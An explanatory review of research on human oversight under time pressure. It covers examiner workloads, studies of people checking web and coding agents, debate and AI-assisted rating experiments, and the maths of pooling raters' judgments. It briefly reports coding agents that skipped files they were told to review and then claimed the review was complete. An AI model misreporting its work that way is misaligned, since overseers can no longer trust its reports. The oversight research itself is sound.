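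Grant rates rose with every promotion. The same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher once the researchers adjusted for years of experience. These are large changes in an office that granted 68% of applications overall.

Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, examiners found 54.6% of the prior art listed in a patent, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 2 to 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, depending on whether the analysis allowed for experience. Rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents, fell by about 5 percentage points as a share of all rejections. The examiners' share of prior art is only a rough guide to how much they searched, because the data cover just granted patents and the mix of those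 patents was changing.

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether a higher grant rate meant that examiners were rejecting fewer sound applications. They looked at about 172,000 US patents whose inventors had also applied for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. For 44.2% of these inventions, both foreign offices granted a patent. Patents that examiners granted at pay grade GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to pass both offices than patents granted at GS-7.

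A modest fall in the share of patents that would pass abroad can mean that the extra patents are much weaker than the rest. Suppose 45 out of 100 patents would pass abroad, and examiners under time pressure then grant 20 more. If the share falls to 40%, 48 of the 120 patents would pass, including only three of the extra 20.

Foreign approval is an imperfect measure of whether a U.S. patent is valid, because a patent that fails in Europe may still be valid in the United States. The comparison also covers only applications that the examiners approved, so it would not show whether examiners with less time also wrongly rejected more good applications.

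### Other explanations for the extra grants

Promotions change more than an examiner's hours. Still, growing more lenient with age seems unlikely to explain why grant rates rise on promotion, because examiners reach each grade after different numbers of years, and within a grade their grant rates eventually fell. The rate jumped on promotion to GS-14 and was more than 5 percentage points lower by an examiner's ninth year in that grade. Examiners may gradually learn to build a case for rejection faster, and each promotion takes away some of the time this saves them.

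The same pattern makes higher pay an unlikely cause. Examiners also get raises within a grade, without losing any hours, and their grant rates did not keep climbing with those raises.

A preference for promoting lenient examiners probably doesn't explain the rise in grants, because comparing examiners only with themselves removes any lasting differences between them. The examiners who were promoted fastest were also less inclined to grant than those who were promoted slowly. The applications didn't change much either. From GS-11 upwards, the share from large organisations and the share filed earlier in Europe or Japan stayed almost flat. Grants rose in all 37 groups of technologies, although in a few of them the rise started only after the first promotion.

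Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. Examiners gain the power to sign some decisions alone at the upper stage of GS-13, and all decisions at GS-14. But 14.8 of the 18.6 points had already appeared when examiners first reached GS-13, before they had that power. Supervisors might still have informally relaxed their checks at earlier grades. Frakes and Wasserman reply that obviousness rejections fell the most, as expected if examiners were short of time. This argument is weaker than the others, because an examiner who wanted to do less work would also drop the most laborious task first.

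In a 2017 comment, Frakes and Wasserman warned that the effects of experience and promotion are very hard to separate, especially at the lower grades, where examiners stay only briefly. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is much less so because most rival explanations predict patterns that did not appear.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as many hours as a GS-7 examiner gets would lower the grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. The office would need more examiners or would have to accept a longer queue. Whether the extra hours are worthwhile depends partly on what happens to bad patents later. The legal scholar Mark Lemley suggested in 2001 that they might not be, because few applications ever lead to a lawsuit. Frakes and Wasserman made a rough calculation and found that the savings on litigation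 would exceed the extra salaries. Early review is worth more where no court or other later check can undo a mistake, as when an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file.

### A faster way to check a web agent

People who check AI agents usually have only minutes to do it. Two user studies from 2026 recorded how long people took, but neither varied the time allowed. They can therefore show what people miss at their own pace or under one common limit, but not how much a longer limit would have helped.

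*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Six times, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right figure.

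The second study compared different summaries of the agent's work. People recognized 65% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, compared with 39% when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. But they also spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the checklist and seven with the flowchart, and the two summaries were tested on different tasks. The checklist, the extra time or easier tasks could each explain the better result.

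In the third study, a controlled comparison, twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary interface and four with a new one that linked each checklist item to the matching part of the agent's record. Half of the answers were wrong. Both interfaces had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, after which a timer turned red.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
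| Accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy with the two interfaces differed by two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that this difference came entirely from correct answers, of which people rejected two with the ordinary interface and none with the new one. They caught no more errors with the new interface, accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each, a false-positive rate of 46%.

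Faster review lowers L, so the same staff could check more answers. However, the average time saving was only about 5%. The saving was larger on wrong answers, but with so few participants, those data are also compatible with a slight slowdown.

The rise in confidence is more worrying because people became surer of answers they should have rejected. The researchers had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so the screen showed a green tick if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

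### Programmers who missed hidden defects

A larger study of programming found the same mixture of confidence and missed errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's initial code, which was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch, in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could move on once the checks passed and they were satisfied.

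Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when people caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Finding the defect probably caused part of this difference, because the times cover the whole task and people who found a defect then had to repair the code and test it again. The difference therefore doesn't show that another five minutes of checking would have prevented many of the failures. To measure the effect of extra time, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to get, say, three, six or 12 minutes with the same code.

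Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but it was often the wrong kind. In one task the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

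In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested anything specific to the task's requirements. In five they tested the wrong requirement, in another five they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not understand it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. More time might have helped in those last four cases. In most of the others, participants needed a better idea of what to test, and five more minutes of rerunning the same example would not have given them one.

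The change between the two halves of the study supports this. After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, their success rate with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks in about 92% of cases in both halves, but more of the later checks exposed the defect, and participants were better at recognising it. Practice may explain some of the rise. Skill also mattered, as the six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%.

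Participants also seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern holds up, people reviewing an agent that is usually right will become less careful between its errors, however much time they have.

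Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which saves human time but can give false reassurance. Wang and colleagues report that in 68% of runs in one test, coding agents skipped files they had been told to review. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed to have finished the review or did not mention the skipped files.

Reading the agent's full record may be a better use of a reviewer's time. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically first appeared about a fifth of the way through the run, so a reviewer who read only the last few steps would often miss where they began. These figures may overstate what a human reviewer would notice, because an AI model did the reading and had the information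 that every run had failed.

Overseeing an agent also involves more than checking the result. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers began overseeing the agent while they were configuring it and planning its work. Spending time clarifying the requirements at that stage could save time later, but in the experiments above, timing started only after the task was fixed.

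### A few minutes for each exam question

Hurried review can also leave errors in the answer keys that researchers use to measure AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from dozens of subjects. Experts wrote the questions, and each was supposed to have one clear, easily verified answer. Reviewers with graduate-level training commented on the questions, and the organisers and other experts then approved the final selection.

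FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found published research that directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, one likely reason is that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

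The rule makes sense as a way to cope with limited capacity. If verifying a research-level answer from scratch took a reviewer five hours, 2,500 questions would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. At five minutes each, the questions take a little over 200 hours.

Short reviews were probably not the only cause. FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind the benchmark. The organisers accepted a question only if leading AI models failed to give the official answer, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that test easily. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models give the official answer to 80% of the sound questions but only 5% of the faulty ones. The filter then keeps 20% of the sound questions and 95% of the faulty ones, so a fifth of the questions that reach the reviewers are faulty. Such a filter makes careful review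 more necessary, because the reviewers receive a much worse set of questions than the experts wrote.

The true error rate is disputed. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, checked the answers itself after the criticism and reported 18%. Some of the difference may come from questions on which published studies conflict. Even if 18% of the benchmark's answers are wrong, an AI system that answered every question correctly would score about 82%.

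## Non-experts working with an AI assistant under a time limit

An AI assistant can help a rater do more in a few minutes by searching a long text, explaining an unfamiliar term or setting out the case for an answer. But the assistant may be wrong, and a rater who lacks time or knowledge will find its mistakes hard to notice. Some experiments with non-experts found large gains from this help and others found none. The results depend on what the raters could check and what the researchers compared the assisted raters with.

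### Five minutes with a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the founding experiment, a simplified version of the sandwiching design with two tasks. People had five minutes to answer each four-option question about a long QuALITY story, but no time limit for questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level.

The assistant was a language model the researchers had trained to be helpful in conversation. On QuALITY, the model had the text of the story, but people had to ask it the question themselves. They could clear the conversation and start again if they suspected the model was sticking to a mistake. When the five minutes ran out, the interface submitted whatever answer they had selected. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

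| | QuALITY, five minutes | MMLU, no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| People alone, weighted vote of four | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Model alone, direct answer | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best condition | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| People with the model, average | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 86.0% | 78.0% |

The model did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that a reward model scored highest. People with the assistant still scored about 10 points higher on both tasks.

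On QuALITY, people mostly used the model as a search tool. They asked it for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for the quotation in the story. Even a loose paraphrase often mentioned a distinctive name or object, which removed a hurried reader's main obstacle of not knowing what to search for. The model was less helpful on questions of interpretation, such as the message of a story, because it tended to invent details.

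A reader can check a quotation against a QuALITY story in seconds, but people had no similarly quick way to check an answer to an MMLU exam question about an unfamiliar subject. The confidence ratings are consistent with this difference. With the assistant, average confidence on QuALITY rose from 38% to 75%, close to the actual accuracy of 76.8%, and the calibration error fell from 17 to 7. On MMLU, confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and the calibration error doubled from 6 to 12.

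### Why voting helped assisted readers more

The vote in the table gives more weight to confident people. Each person chose an answer and one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a pure guess) to "certain", which counted as 99%. The rule splits the remaining probability equally among the other three options. It then multiplies the four people's probabilities for each option, and the option with the highest product wins. Suppose three people who are close to guessing choose B with 42% confidence, and a fourth who has found the right passage chooses C with 80%. The product is about 0.0049 for B and 0.0058 for C, so C wins.

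On QuALITY, this vote added 1.4 points for people alone and 9.2 for people with the assistant. Both gains would have been larger if all questions had been equally hard and people's mistakes had been unrelated. Even an unweighted vote of four would then have raised accuracy to about 62% for people alone and about 93% for people with the assistant.

People alone probably gained so little because they got stuck on the same questions. When five minutes was too short to find the deciding passage, all four had to guess, and the question writers had designed the wrong options to tempt hurried readers. In the extreme case, all four would know the answers to the same 31% of questions and guess blindly on the rest, and their vote would score 48.6%, the same as one person.

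Each person had a different conversation with the assistant. One might get the right quotation while another got a vague or invented answer, so they were less likely to make the same mistakes. The person with the quotation also had good reason to report high confidence, which counts in an answer's favor under the voting rule.

The pattern was reversed on MMLU, which supports this explanation. Voting added 8.8 points for people working alone, who presumably knew different facts, but only 2.6 for people who had all consulted the same model. A shared assistant can therefore make people's mistakes either less alike or more alike, depending on whether they can check what it tells them. The evidence is thin, though, because only four people took part in each vote, and a gain of 1.4 points on 100 questions is one or two questions.

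The assisted group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 89 of the 100 QuALITY questions, but the vote was right on only 88% of those questions.

The vote also took more rater time. Four people with five minutes each use up to 20 minutes in total, about as long as one person needs to read the whole story. In the untimed version of QuALITY, Pang and colleagues' readers did better than this vote while working alone and without a model. For a single question about a story, it may therefore be better to have one person read for 20 minutes than to have four people spend five minutes each with this assistant.

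### The excluded participants and the revealed answers

Five people worked on each task, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each task's results because sandwiching requires people who lack some ability the model has. Without help, the two excluded people scored 89% on QuALITY and 84% on MMLU, far better than the other participants and better than the model.

Including them would have raised the average for people alone to about 57% on QuALITY and 63% on MMLU, but the assistant would still have shown a benefit. Even if the fast reader gained nothing from it, the average gain on QuALITY across all five people would have been about 23 points instead of 28. But the exclusion makes it harder to tell whether the assistant helps the most able raters. This would matter to a team hiring raters, because the fast reader working alone scored higher than the weighted vote of four assisted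 people.

The researchers also showed people the correct answer after each question to help them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This is an important departure from the sandwiching design, in which raters are supposed to work out for themselves when their method is reliable.

The feedback probably did little to inflate the scores. Assisted accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves, though this comparison would miss anything people learned from the first few questions. People also answered the assisted questions first, so anything they learned would have helped them on the unassisted ones and made the assistant look less useful.

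### A price for each extra round

A fixed time limit gives an easy question as much time as a hard one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) instead let judges decide when to stop and penalized them for continuing. They also used hard QuALITY questions, with two possible answers, but the judges could not see the story at all. Two debaters who had read it each argued for a different answer. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including at most 250 quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions, then gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round.

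The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Without the penalty, giving 90% to the right answer scores −0.15 and giving 90% to the wrong one scores −3.32, so false confidence is expensive. Judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Their score affected only their place on a leaderboard, since they earned an hourly wage.

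Consider a judge who is 70% sure of answer A. The expected score from stopping now is

0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) = −0.88.

The judge is 70% confident and thinks another round has a two-in-three chance of raising that to 90% and a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 30%. The expected score would be −0.47 at 90% and −0.88 at 30%, for a weighted average of −0.61. The extra penalty of 0.05 lowers this to −0.66, which is still better than the −0.88 expected from stopping now, so the judge should continue. If the next round were equally likely to move the judge to 75% or 65%, the expected score after the penalty would be −0.92, and the judge should stop. At 70% confidence, another round is worth the penalty if the judge expects it to shift that confidence by at least about 12 points in either direction.

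The rule leads to good stopping decisions only if judges know how uncertain they are. In debates between people, judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. A judge who reports 95% confidence expects to score −0.29 by stopping, but will average −0.58 if right only 88% of the time. This judge expects only about half the improvement in score that further evidence could bring, and so is likely to stop too soon.

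### Debate against a single advisor

Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people. Judges were right in 74% of 96 sessions in which they instead questioned a single advisor, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. These sessions were also longer, averaging 4.0 rounds against 2.7 for debates.

The average score was −0.89 with debate and −1.24 with a single advisor. Judges with a single advisor would therefore have scored better by answering 50% and stopping immediately. They lost points for the extra rounds, which did not reliably help them tell whether the advisor was honest, and dishonest advisors fooled them 40% of the time.

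Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, played the debaters and advisors. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single advisor. GPT-4 repeated itself, supplied few useful quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. The comparison between human debaters and single human advisors also has weaknesses. The researchers added the single-advisor condition several months after the debates began, with a somewhat different group of people, and six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team.

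Some judges stopped too early. In 33% of the mistakes judges made in debates between people, the judge either decided after one round (25%) or stopped immediately after switching to the other answer (8%). In both cases the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning that led to the verdict. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind.

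This might prevent fewer mistakes than the 33% suggests. There were only about 24 wrong verdicts, so the figure represents about eight sessions. The researchers also did not report how many correct verdicts came after a single round. If a similar share of them did, early stopping would not distinguish bad judgments from good ones. A session could also have several faults at once. In 38% of the mistakes, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, which another round might not have fixed.

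In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of rounds at three, so nobody could stop early. Their 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o, spending about 11 minutes on each claim. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single advisor barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The study didn't test letting judges choose when to stop, so it can't show whether fixing the rounds helped. The researchers gave the AI debaters reference sources, so the results suggest that debaters can be useful when they have good evidence.

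The single advisor in Rahman and colleagues' study also argued for the wrong answer about half the time. When judges began with the right answer and the advisor argued against it, only 49.3% of them were still right at the end. This design is a useful test of how well people resist a misleading advisor, but it makes the alternative to debate look worse than it would with an ordinary assistant, which usually gives the answer it rates most likely.

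### Deferring to a model that is usually right

People can do well with an ordinary assistant simply by believing it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected that this explained part of the success in the founding experiment. In its conversation records, they found that people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when people did not consult the model. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

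This would happen if people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. By a rough calculation, people using that strategy would score about 76% on MMLU, close to the 75.4% that the assisted group scored. People alone scored 57.2%, which corresponds to knowing about 43% of the answers and guessing the others. The calculation assumes that they answer those 43% themselves and accept the model's direct answer on the remaining questions, and that the model is right on 57.2% of those.

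The calculation favors the deference explanation, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. The message counts are also weak evidence, since hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the result requires very little skill at detecting the model's errors, and the advantage would shrink as models became able to answer everything the raters can.

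On QuALITY, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. The later conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), argues that deference would not have worked there because people had no time to read the story. But the same rough calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, so deference may have contributed there too. Assisted readers scored higher, at 76.8%, plausibly because they tended to check quotations.

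Recchia and colleagues then tested raters on subjects they were expected to know little about. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could query GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and received instructions describing the tactics that had seemed to work in the founding experiment. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

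People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. But the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of them.

The published figures reveal how they lost those four points. The model had been wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and people ended up right on 72 of these. But they ended up wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly. In general, let a be the model's accuracy, r the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and w the share of its right answers that people spoil. People improve on the model only if

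(1 − a) × r > a × w,

or equivalently if r/w is greater than a/(1 − a). With a model that is right 75% of the time, people must be at least three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. In this experiment they were about twice as likely.

Half the participants also saw arguments that the model had written for both options. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. The arguments did seem to help when the model's original answer was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. The prospect of a £6 bonus had no detectable effect.

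### Twenty minutes of research

Seven minutes with no outside sources may not have been enough. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues therefore recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first impression, read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

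People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it were right 74% of the time. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Although each person did up to 16 hours of research, neither group was more accurate on average than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer within seconds would have been.

Researching the questions made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. This is reasonable in a single case, since failing to find an objection is some evidence that an answer is right. But people who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers as they learn more. The average rise therefore points to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Alternatively, the evidence available to them may have been misleading.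 GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, so misleading search results for a few of these could have had a large effect.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that the assistant lowered the best participants' scores, but it does show that some non-experts could find most of the answers in the time available.

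Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for either method, but they think the finding is only weak evidence about whether more elaborate methods can work. They tested simple methods on two-option questions, with raters who lacked expertise, and did not test debates with several rounds. Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. The second experiment was designed to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one.

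They argue that any such method should have to beat an assistant that gives its own best answer. They knew of no published experiment with human judges in which a method had beaten a leading model giving its best answer. Michael et al. and Rahman et al. had compared debate with an advisor who was wrong about half the time, and such an advisor is easier to beat.

### Ten minutes or thirty, with early or late access

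All these experiments varied the kind of help people received, but none randomly assigned them different amounts of time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) varied both. Its 393 participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. They read seven documents of mixed relevance and reliability, and wrote an essay explaining their decision.

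Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In earlier trials without a limit, people had taken about 20 minutes. Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o throughout, some only in the first third of their time and some only in the last third, while others had no access. The chatbot had access to all seven documents. The essay score depended mainly on the number of valid arguments, references to documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy.

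| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Extra time helped people much more if they started without the model. They gained three or four points from the additional 20 minutes, while those who had the model from the start gained about one. People with continuous access also opened fewer documents while writing. When given 30 minutes, they opened an average of 2.4, compared with 3.6 for people without access. An early summary may have led them to decide what was important, so they had less reason to return to the sources.

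Zhi and colleagues report that early help is useful under time pressure but harmful when there is enough time. The evidence for the harm is weaker. Although the overall pattern was statistically clear, no two essay scores in the 30-minute group differed by more than chance could explain. There is firmer evidence that people who had the model from the start gained much less from the extra time.

Participants also rated each document as trustworthy, untrustworthy or mixed, a task closer to what an overseer does. With 30 minutes, people who had continuous access correctly rated 34.0% of the documents, compared with 44.3% for people with no access. With 10 minutes, the figures were 28.3% and 35.3%, a gap that could be due to chance.

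The researchers urge caution about this result. A gap of ten percentage points is less than one document out of seven. Answers of "I don't know" and "I didn't read this" also counted as wrong, so some people may have scored badly because they skipped documents rather than misjudged them. That would still matter for oversight, since a rater who relies on a summary never sees the signs that a source is unreliable.

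Access in the last third was more encouraging. With 30 minutes, these participants made about as many arguments as people without the model, but their essays were less one-sided. Some wrote a draft, asked the chatbot for pros and cons, and then added points from the other side. A team could try the same order in rating work by having raters examine the evidence and record a judgment before they see the assistant's. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment did not test this, because participants gave their first impressions before doing any research.

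No published study appears to have varied raters' time limits with a current frontier assistant. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models in the other experiments are mostly older. *GIM*, a benchmark released in May 2026, had people work with the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave everyone the same five hours for 20 tasks. Participants could paste in the model's answer when time was short, though the instructions asked them to treat this as a fallback.

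Results from older models may not apply to newer ones. A better assistant finds relevant evidence faster, which should make short time limits less damaging, but it is also harder for raters to improve on. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, raters improve on it only if they are more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. An experiment with such an assistant would need to report both rates at each time limit, and include enough wrong answers to measure how often raters correct them.

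## Combining the judgments of separate raters

Pooling separate judgments multiplies the rater time spent on each output. How much pooling improves accuracy depends on the raters' skill and the rule for combining their verdicts.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the basic case in 1785. In his theorem, a panel decides by majority vote between two possible answers, one of them right. Every rater has the same probability p of choosing the right answer, and the raters are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes one. If p is above 50%, adding two raters to an odd-sized panel always makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If p is below 50%, accuracy falls toward zero as the panel grows.

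A panel of three gets the right answer if all three raters are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). For raters who are each 75% accurate, both terms equal 0.422, so the vote is right 84.4% of the time. For any odd number of raters n,

P(majority right) = the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right.

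| Accuracy of one rater | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 37.9% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 95.1% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Voting improves accuracy only when individual raters already beat chance, and it helps little when they barely do. Matching one rater who is right 90% of the time takes a vote of about 40 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time. On questions with more than two options, raters can gain from voting even if they are right less than half the time, as long as they choose the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

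Even when raters beat chance on average, a majority vote may add little accuracy, because most raters may be wrong on some questions. Suppose raters are 90% accurate on three quarters of the questions and 30% accurate on the rest, where something misleads them. Each rater is right 75% of the time overall. A majority vote of five raters is right only 78.4% of the time, compared with 89.6% if all the questions were equally hard. A panel of thousands would fall back to 75%, because it would get every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong.

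### How many approvals to require

Raters who check AI outputs often make one kind of mistake much more than the other. Suppose each rater accepts 90% of correct outputs but also 60% of wrong ones. Each rater is then worse than chance at spotting wrong outputs, and a majority vote would catch even fewer of them. A panel of five would accept 99% of the correct outputs and 68% of the wrong ones.

The team can fix this by requiring four approvals out of five. The panel then accepts 92% of the correct outputs and only 34% of the wrong ones, so it does better than a single rater on both. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, call such a threshold a quorum. It should lie between the rates at which one rater approves wrong and correct outputs, here 60% and 90%, so the team needs to know those rates at least roughly. *Quorums enable optimal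 pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* shows for which combinations of error costs and base rates a simple majority is the wrong threshold.

The choice would matter a great deal when people review an agent's actions. In Anthropic's test, people approved 86.4% of the planted dangerous commands. If three independent people with that error rate voted by majority, they would approve 95%. If all three had to approve, 65% would get through. That is still far too many, and the panel would also block about 9% of harmless requests if each person approved 97% of them.

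### Averaging numerical estimates

Raters sometimes give a number instead of a verdict, such as a quality score or the probability that a program has a bug. Each estimate can be written as

estimate = truth + b + e,

where b is a bias that all the raters share and e is an error that varies at random from one rater to the next. When someone averages the estimates, errors that are too high tend to cancel errors that are too low. The bias is in every estimate, so it stays in the average. If σ is the standard deviation of the random errors and they are independent, the expected squared error of an average of n estimates is

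b² + σ²/n.

Suppose raters score answers out of 100, give long answers 8 points too many, and make random errors with a standard deviation of 12 points. For a long answer, the square root of the expected squared error, a rough guide to the usual size of a mistake, is 14.4 points for one rater, 10.0 for an average of four and 8.2 for an average of 36. Adding more raters cannot bring it below 8. Repeating the exercise would not reveal the problem, because another 36 raters would produce a similar average that was probably about as wrong.

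In the best-known example of successful averaging, Francis Galton analyzed a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* recounts that the average was within 1% of the actual weight. The crowd must have had very little shared bias, which is much less clear for people judging an AI system's work.

Averaging is still safer than voting in one respect, because the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. If the truth is 60 and two raters say 70 and 90, their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500, while their average of 80 has a squared error of 400. Majority voting has no similar guarantee. If each rater is right 45% of the time, the majority is right less often than a single rater.

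### Giving better raters more weight

A majority vote gives a careful expert and a careless guesser equal weight. Suppose one member of a panel is 90% accurate and the other four are 60% accurate. If their judgments are independent, the majority is right only 78.6% of the time, so the panel would be more accurate if it used the expert's judgment alone.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse the best rule for such panels, which Nitzan and Paroush found in 1982. Each rater's vote gets the weight

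w = log(p / (1 − p)),

and the answer with the larger total wins. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the rater is right. If the raters are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by this fraction. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

With natural logarithms, a rater who is 90% accurate has a weight of 2.20, one at 75% has 1.10, and one at 60% has 0.41. A rater at 50% has a weight of zero, and one at 40% has a negative weight, so the rule counts that rater's vote for the other answer. In the example, the four weaker raters have a combined weight of 1.62 and cannot outvote the expert, which raises the panel's accuracy to 90%. Six such raters could outvote the expert if they all agreed.

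To use this rule, the team has to know each rater's accuracy, which it usually has to estimate from a short test. A rater who got ten out of ten right would appear 100% accurate and get infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich point out that once accuracies are uncertain, no rule is best for every set of raters. A team can get a definite answer by starting from a belief about how accurate raters tend to be. If it treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test, a rater who then gets k out of m items right has the weight log((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)). A rater who got ten out of ten right would have a weight of 2.40, the same as a rater known to be about 92% accurate.

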